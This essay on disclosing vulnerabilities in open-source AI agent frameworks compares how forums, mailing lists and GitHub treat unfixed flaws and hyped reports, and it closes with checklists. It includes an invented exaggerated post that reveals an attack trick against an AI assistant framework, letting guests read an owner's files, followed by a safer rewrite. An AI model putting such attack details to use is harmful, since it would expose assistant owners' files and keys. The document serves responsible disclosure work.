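ZeroClaw, another open-source agent project, tells people to report vulnerabilities through GitHub's private form, not in public issues. Its maintainers aim to acknowledge a report within 48 hours, assess it within a week and fix critical flaws within two weeks. OpenClaw also asks for private reports. *SECURITY.md* (2026), the security policy of the widely used text editor Vim, asks reporters not to discuss a problem publicly until the maintainers have dealt with it. curl's public labels for minor flaws are still an exception.

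OpenClaw goes further with its skill registry, ClawHub, and by default doesn't publish vulnerabilities in the service. It runs ClawHub on its own servers, so users have no update to install and lose less from not being told than they would with a framework. But someone whose access token leaked through such a flaw would still need to know.

Chat servers make accidental disclosure easier, because people type quickly and many others may be reading. OpenClaw lists a #security channel on its Discord server as a contact, on the same page where it directs vulnerability reports elsewhere. A reporter in a hurry could post details in the channel by mistake. It is safer to use the channel only to ask for a private contact.

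Volunteers moderate that server, and one administrator makes the final decisions, according to the public repository where OpenClaw documents how it runs its community. The same staff run the r/OpenClaw and r/Clawdbot forums on Reddit. Anyone can propose a policy change by opening an issue in the repository. Appeals against a moderator's decision go through a separate form.

### Mailing lists for technical detail

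The oss-security mailing list is for public discussion of flaws in open-source software. Under its charter, moderators check newcomers' messages until they have shown that they post responsibly. A reporter can first report some flaws to the private list for Linux distributors, but then has to post them to oss-security. The charter recommends skipping the private list in most cases.

People can discuss a flaw on the mailing list before it is fixed. In October 2014, after information leaked about a flaw in SSL 3.0, an old encryption protocol, a subscriber suggested that people shouldn't repeat it on the list. The list's moderator, who uses the name Solar Designer, called the idea ridiculous but published the suggestion. In *list policy*, Solar Designer (2014) explained that relevant messages go out without deliberate delay. He would even accept rumours if the poster warned readers how unreliable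 they were.

The moderators are stricter about form. Solar Designer (2024) told a volunteer that the subject line must name the software, the affected version and the type of flaw where these apply. The message itself must contain the essential details, so that it stays useful if every linked page disappears. A company therefore can't use the list just to send readers to its blog.

The Full Disclosure mailing list gives reporters even more freedom than Bugtraq. The list's *Fulldisclosure* supports researchers' right to decide how to disclose what they find. The main test in SecWiki's *Full Disclosure Mailing List Moderation Guidelines* is whether a message contains enough useful security information to justify sending it to 11,000 people (the membership in March 2015). The moderators want as much technical detail as the poster can provide.

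The list's moderators normally reject requests for a company's security contact. If a vendor ignores reports or doesn't publish an address, they recommend sending the full details to the list in the hope that the vendor will see them. This is poor advice for an agent framework run by two volunteers, who may have missed a GitHub notification. The moderators generally don't verify what people post, and they warn that running an exploit from the list can be disastrous.

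Reddit's r/netsec, a security forum with volunteer moderators, also favours technical material. A post there should explain how an attack works rather than only report that one happened.

### Forums for general discussion

Hacker News is a site where users submit links and vote on them, and most of its users aren't security specialists. Its guidelines mainly cover titles and conduct rather than exploit code. The site asks users to keep an article's original title unless it is misleading or linkbait, to cut gratuitous numbers from it, and not to ask others for votes.

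Rules on forums for AI builders are mainly meant to keep out spam. The forum of DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, has a rule headed *Prohibited* against vague AI-written stories and posts that disguise a brand mention as a "personal journey". OpenAI's *Community rules* forbids unsolicited advertising and requests for advice about illegal activity. An explanation of how an OpenClaw flaw works could comply with both sets of rules, but a request for help breaking into somebody's assistant would not.

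LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, has a topic tag for "information hazards", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for true information that could cause harm. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* reserves the tag for discussing such information, not for posting it, and warns that too much control is also harmful.

*Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (2020) explains why an administrator refused a request to delete a post criticising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during the coronavirus pandemic. The administrator argued that people needed to know how far to trust official advice, and that public criticism during a crisis was more likely to produce improvements. If a post instead contained a design for a disease that could kill 1% of humanity, the administrator would move it back to the author's drafts, talk to the author, and introduce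 them to people who had thought about the risks.

The essay also says biosecurity specialists agree on suppressing information about weaknesses that adversaries could attack now. An unfixed flaw in an agent framework could also be attacked now, though it threatens far less harm, and the essay doesn't say how LessWrong would treat one. LessWrong judges each case separately, which makes the outcome hard to predict. For example, the administrator first cited advice on escaping quarantine as something to remove, then added a note doubting that example.

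The table shows how these places would probably treat a working attack on a flaw that has no fix.

| Where someone posts it | Is it allowed? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's or ZeroClaw's issue tracker | No, the project wants a private report | The project's maintainers |
| oss-security | Yes, if the software is open source | The list's moderators |
| Full Disclosure | Yes, and the moderators prefer full detail | Volunteer moderators |
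| Hacker News | No specific rule against linking to it | Moderators, helped by users who flag posts |
| LessWrong | Depends on how much harm it could do | The site's administrators |
| A GitHub repository | Yes, unless people are using GitHub to deliver the attack | GitHub, with a right of appeal |

GitHub's permission doesn't override a project's own policy. A reporter could publish an exploit for an unfixed OpenClaw flaw in a personal repository without breaking GitHub's rules, while ignoring OpenClaw's request for a private report.

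### How GitHub rewrote its rule on exploits

GitHub adopted its current position in 2021, after it removed a proof of concept for a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, an email server that attackers were targeting at the time. Many people accused GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its parent company. GitHub replied that its policies already prohibited proofs of concept for flaws under active attack, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. Critics complained that similar exploits for other companies' products had stayed up, but SecurityWeek reported that GitHub had removed some of those too, which weakens the accusation.

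On 29 April 2021, GitHub's chief security officer published a draft rule in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021) and asked for comments until 1 June. Hanley wanted to separate harmful content from code that is only stored in a repository for research. But the draft banned exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". Researchers could reasonably worry that this covered any exploit for a flaw that criminals were also using.

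GitHub published the final version of its revised policy on exploits and malware on 4 June 2021. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) acknowledges that people could have read the earlier wording as hostile to research. The new policy explicitly permits "dual-use" material, which can help both defenders and attackers, and GitHub assumes that whoever posts it means well. The policy prohibits using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as data loss or downtime. It also includes a way to appeal.

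Today, GitHub may restrict dual-use code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using the site itself to distribute an exploit. It usually starts by requiring a login to see the code, and removes the code only as a last resort. Under this rule, the Exchange proof of concept might well have stayed online, because attacks on Exchange alone would not have justified removing it.

The exception for research doesn't cover npm, the registry people use to install OpenClaw. GitHub, which runs npm, considers it a place for installing and running code. Someone who wants to share a proof of concept should put it in a clearly labelled repository, never in an installable package.

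### Rules made by moderators and projects

When Josh Bressers drafted the charter for the oss-security mailing list in 2008, he included a request not to send working exploits. He wanted test cases that triggered a flaw, not tools for breaking into machines (Bressers, 2008). By October 2014, Solar Designer was no longer enforcing the request and said he had always been tempted to delete it. After a subscriber asked why he didn't, he deleted it on 4 November, explaining that it was "trying to address a problem we didn't have" (Solar Designer, 2014). He added that he wasn't encouraging people to post ready-made attacks.

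AI models can now help turn a test case into an attack, so a mailing list that banned exploits but allowed test cases would gain little protection from the ban.

A forum's ability to publish unwelcome research depends on having an operator who will withstand legal threats and removal demands. The original Full-Disclosure mailing list, which was unmoderated and accepted exploit code, closed in March 2014 because of legal threats. Fyodor, who runs a large archive of security mailing lists, restarted it with volunteer moderators. In his announcement, *Full Disclosure Mailing List*, he said he was used to such threats and demands and usually ignored them.

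Projects can change their policies by editing a file, as Vim's maintainers did in 2026 when they added instructions about AI to SECURITY.md. Reporters now have to explain why the behaviour is a security problem and carefully review any AI-written report before sending it.

Hacker News added a written ban on bots and generated comments in March 2026. According to its moderator dang, the site had never allowed them, but he was at first reluctant to add this to the formal guidelines because he thought it arguably followed from the existing rules and the technology was changing too quickly. In another comment in 2026, dang said the site would probably start asking users why they had flagged a post. Their answers could help moderators distinguish a complaint about a dangerous exploit from an attempt to bury criticism of a popular product.

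### Why people exaggerate flaws

Researchers can list a CVE number on a CV, but they get nothing comparable for spending a week testing a framework and finding it sound. OpenClaw describes every CVE against its software as a "career trophy" and complains that the security industry rewards people for disclosing flaws instead of fixing them. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, would give more credit to someone who found and fixed a flaw than to someone who filed a report with a frightening title. He has an obvious interest in seeing fewer such reports, but the project's high rejection rate for reports marked critical supports his complaint.

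Bounties can add to the number of poor reports. curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after receiving many reports that sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could exploit. But people kept sending poor reports even without the prospect of payment, so bounties were only part of the cause.

Security companies also publish research to attract customers. OX Security's headline about the Model Context Protocol led with a download count far larger than the number of exposed servers the company had found. Ethiack advertised in the title of its OpenClaw write-up that the attack had taken under two hours to find. The time is relevant to someone buying a hacking tool, but it doesn't help an OpenClaw owner decide what to do. Both companies had found real problems, so moderators can't simply reject posts by companies with something to sell.

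A catchy name such as "Clinejection" or "Dirty Frag" is easier to remember and search for than a CVE number. But whoever finds a flaw can name it without anyone else checking how serious it is, so readers may pay more attention to a flaw with a catchy name than to a more serious one that has only a number.

Maintainers have the opposite incentive, since calling a flaw expected behaviour makes their software look safer. OpenClaw objected that *Agents of Chaos* presented an assistant with disabled guardrails as normal, and the paper has since added a short acknowledgement about the guardrails. To correct for exaggeration by either side, readers need to know which settings the test used, what access the attacker started with, and what the attacker gained.

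### Rules against hype

Forums can't remove these incentives, but they can require information that makes exaggeration harder.

| Problem | Existing rule | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters want credit for a CVE | Vim asks why the bug is a security issue, and OpenClaw asks for demonstrated impact | A real attack that works only with unusual settings |
| Companies want publicity | Full Disclosure rejects advertising but accepts genuine research published partly for PR | Real research that overstates how many people are affected |
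| Writers want an alarming title | oss-security asks for the software, version and type of flaw | A severity claim in the message that nobody has checked |
| Posters hide a commercial interest | DeepLearning.AI bans disguised brand mentions | A post that never mentions the writer's employer |

A stronger rule would require every poster to name their employer and any related product they sell. Naming them takes one sentence and wouldn't stop companies from publishing useful work.

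*CVE-2026-29167* (Covener, 2026) shows that a good announcement can be plain. The subject line gives the CVE number, the Apache web server, the affected module and the type of memory error. The message gives the version that contains the fix. It also credits both the finder and the security company he works for, which gives the company publicity without a sales pitch.

Hacker News's preference for original titles works less well for security posts. It stops a submitter from making a calm article sound alarming, but it also keeps a company's alarming title unless someone decides it is misleading. For example, "Porter flaw exposes every owner's files" would be misleading if only invited guests could exploit the flaw.

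### When strict rules hide a real warning

In June 2026 David Wheeler proposed moving routine vulnerability reports from oss-security to a separate list because he expected the growing number of AI-found flaws to drive human readers away. Solar Designer (2026) acknowledged the problem but rejected the solution, because moderators would have to decide which flaws were noteworthy. Traffic was also still below its peak, with 455 messages in May compared with 485 in October 2014, and new subscribers were still joining as others left.

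He asked people to group related flaws instead. By mid-June, oss-security had received 25 messages about GPAC, a set of multimedia tools, when two would have been enough. Vim's maintainers, by contrast, want issues reported one at a time. The difference makes sense because Vim's maintainers have to investigate every report, while each message to the list interrupts all its readers.

Three months later, an account describing itself as an "automated security researcher" sent oss-security several AI-written posts. It claimed to have notified a vendor on 9 September and received no response, but the posts arrived that same day. In *AI slops from Eve*, Solar Designer (2026) concluded that the vendor either had no time to reply or never received a report. He reluctantly published three of the posts because he couldn't rule out that they had some value.

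A rough calculation supports publishing doubtful posts. If 11,000 readers each spend ten seconds on a post, it takes about 31 hours of their time. If a true warning would save them 1,000 hours of cleaning up after attacks, publishing is worthwhile when the post has more than about a 3% chance of being true. The calculation fails if worthless posts become so common that readers stop looking, which was Wheeler's concern. It also leaves out the harm from posts that include a working attack, which can be much greater than the wasted time.

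A ban on AI writing can also keep maintainers from seeing real vulnerability reports. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, found that the overwhelming majority of its vulnerability reports contained AI-generated text. Its security team therefore stopped forwarding reports to any GNOME project that bans such text in issues. The team closes the report and tells the project's maintainers that it exists, but they may be unable to read it because they don't have access to confidential issues in the team's tracker. GNOME suggests that projects exempt vulnerability reports from the ban.

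Rules against discussing unfixed flaws can also protect a project from embarrassment. Cline's maintainers closed Johann Rehberger's public complaint about unread security reports. The complaint was about the maintainers' conduct, and users had good reason to know about it. Moderators can remove the steps of an attack while leaving up a statement such as "I reported a serious flaw 35 days ago and have had no reply". LessWrong's administrator similarly distinguished dangerous technical designs from criticism of an institution.

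Independent forums such as Hacker News and oss-security matter because critics can use them without OpenClaw's permission. The project's community staff run its Discord server and its two Reddit forums, so someone whose criticism they removed from one might not be welcome on the others. I found no evidence that they have done this.

Projects can help forum moderators and other outsiders check an alarming post. In a major incident, such as a broken embargo with an exploit already available, curl appoints one person to answer public questions and announces the incident through its own website, mailing lists or chat channel. Anyone who doubts an announcement can ask at least two members of the security team. Most small agent projects could adopt these practices with little effort.

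### Rewriting an exaggerated post

Suppose the maintainers of Porter, the invented framework, still haven't fixed the flaw that exposes owners' files to guests when the reporter's 30-day deadline expires on 31 March 2027. The reporter's employer wants to post this:

> **PORTERGEDDON: critical zero-day lets ANYONE hijack your AI assistant!**
>
> Porter is completely broken and millions of users are at risk. All we did was rename a guest conversation to match the owner's, and every file was ours. The maintainers don't care about your security. Our AI scanner caught this in minutes. Book a demo today!

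This manages to help attackers more than users. It reveals the trick, but doesn't mention that the attacker needs an invitation or that owners can protect themselves by turning off guest access. A better post would be:

> In Porter 2.3.0 to 2.4.1, guests you have invited to your assistant can read files in your home folder. People without an invitation can't use this flaw. No fix is available yet, so I recommend turning off guest access until there is one. If you don't trust everyone you have invited, I also recommend replacing any passwords or keys stored in those files. I confirmed the flaw on a default installation of 2.4.1, using two accounts of my own, and I don't know of any attacks. I reported it privately to the maintainers on 1 March with a 30-day deadline. They replied on 3 March but haven't given a release date. I'll publish the technical details when a fix is out, or on 30 April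 at the latest. I work for a company that sells a security scanner.

The new version still gives attackers a clue, because it mentions guests and files, and a capable model might find the flaw from that. But owners need the same information to decide whether to turn off guest access, so the clue is worth giving once the deadline has passed. Before then, the reporter should keep even this version private unless attacks have begun.

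The dates let readers judge the maintainers' response without anyone accusing the maintainers of not caring. The maintainers can also correct a wrong date more easily than they can rebut an insult.

### Checklist for posters

1. Check the project's security policy and the forum's rules on the day you post.
2. If the flaw has no fix, explain why you are publishing now, and leave out the root cause and the proof of concept.
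3. Put the software, the affected versions and the effect in the title.
4. State what an attacker needs first, such as an account, an invitation or a click.
5. Tell users what to do today.
6. Separate what you tested from what you think might be possible, and list any settings you changed.
7. Give the dates of your reports and the replies.
8. Name your employer and anything you sell that relates to the flaw.
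9. Return to correct the post when a fix comes out or someone finds a mistake.

### Checklist for moderators

1. Publish your rule on unfixed flaws, including who decides and how to appeal.
2. If a post reveals an attack that your forum doesn't allow, hide it first and then contact the poster. Copies may already exist, so tell the project's maintainers immediately.
3. Ask the poster to remove the dangerous detail before you reject the whole warning.
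4. Correct a misleading title, and leave a note so that readers know you changed it.
5. Judge a post by its evidence, whether a person or an AI wrote it.
6. Leave up criticism of a project's conduct if it contains no attack details.
7. If you work for the project or one of its competitors, let another moderator decide.
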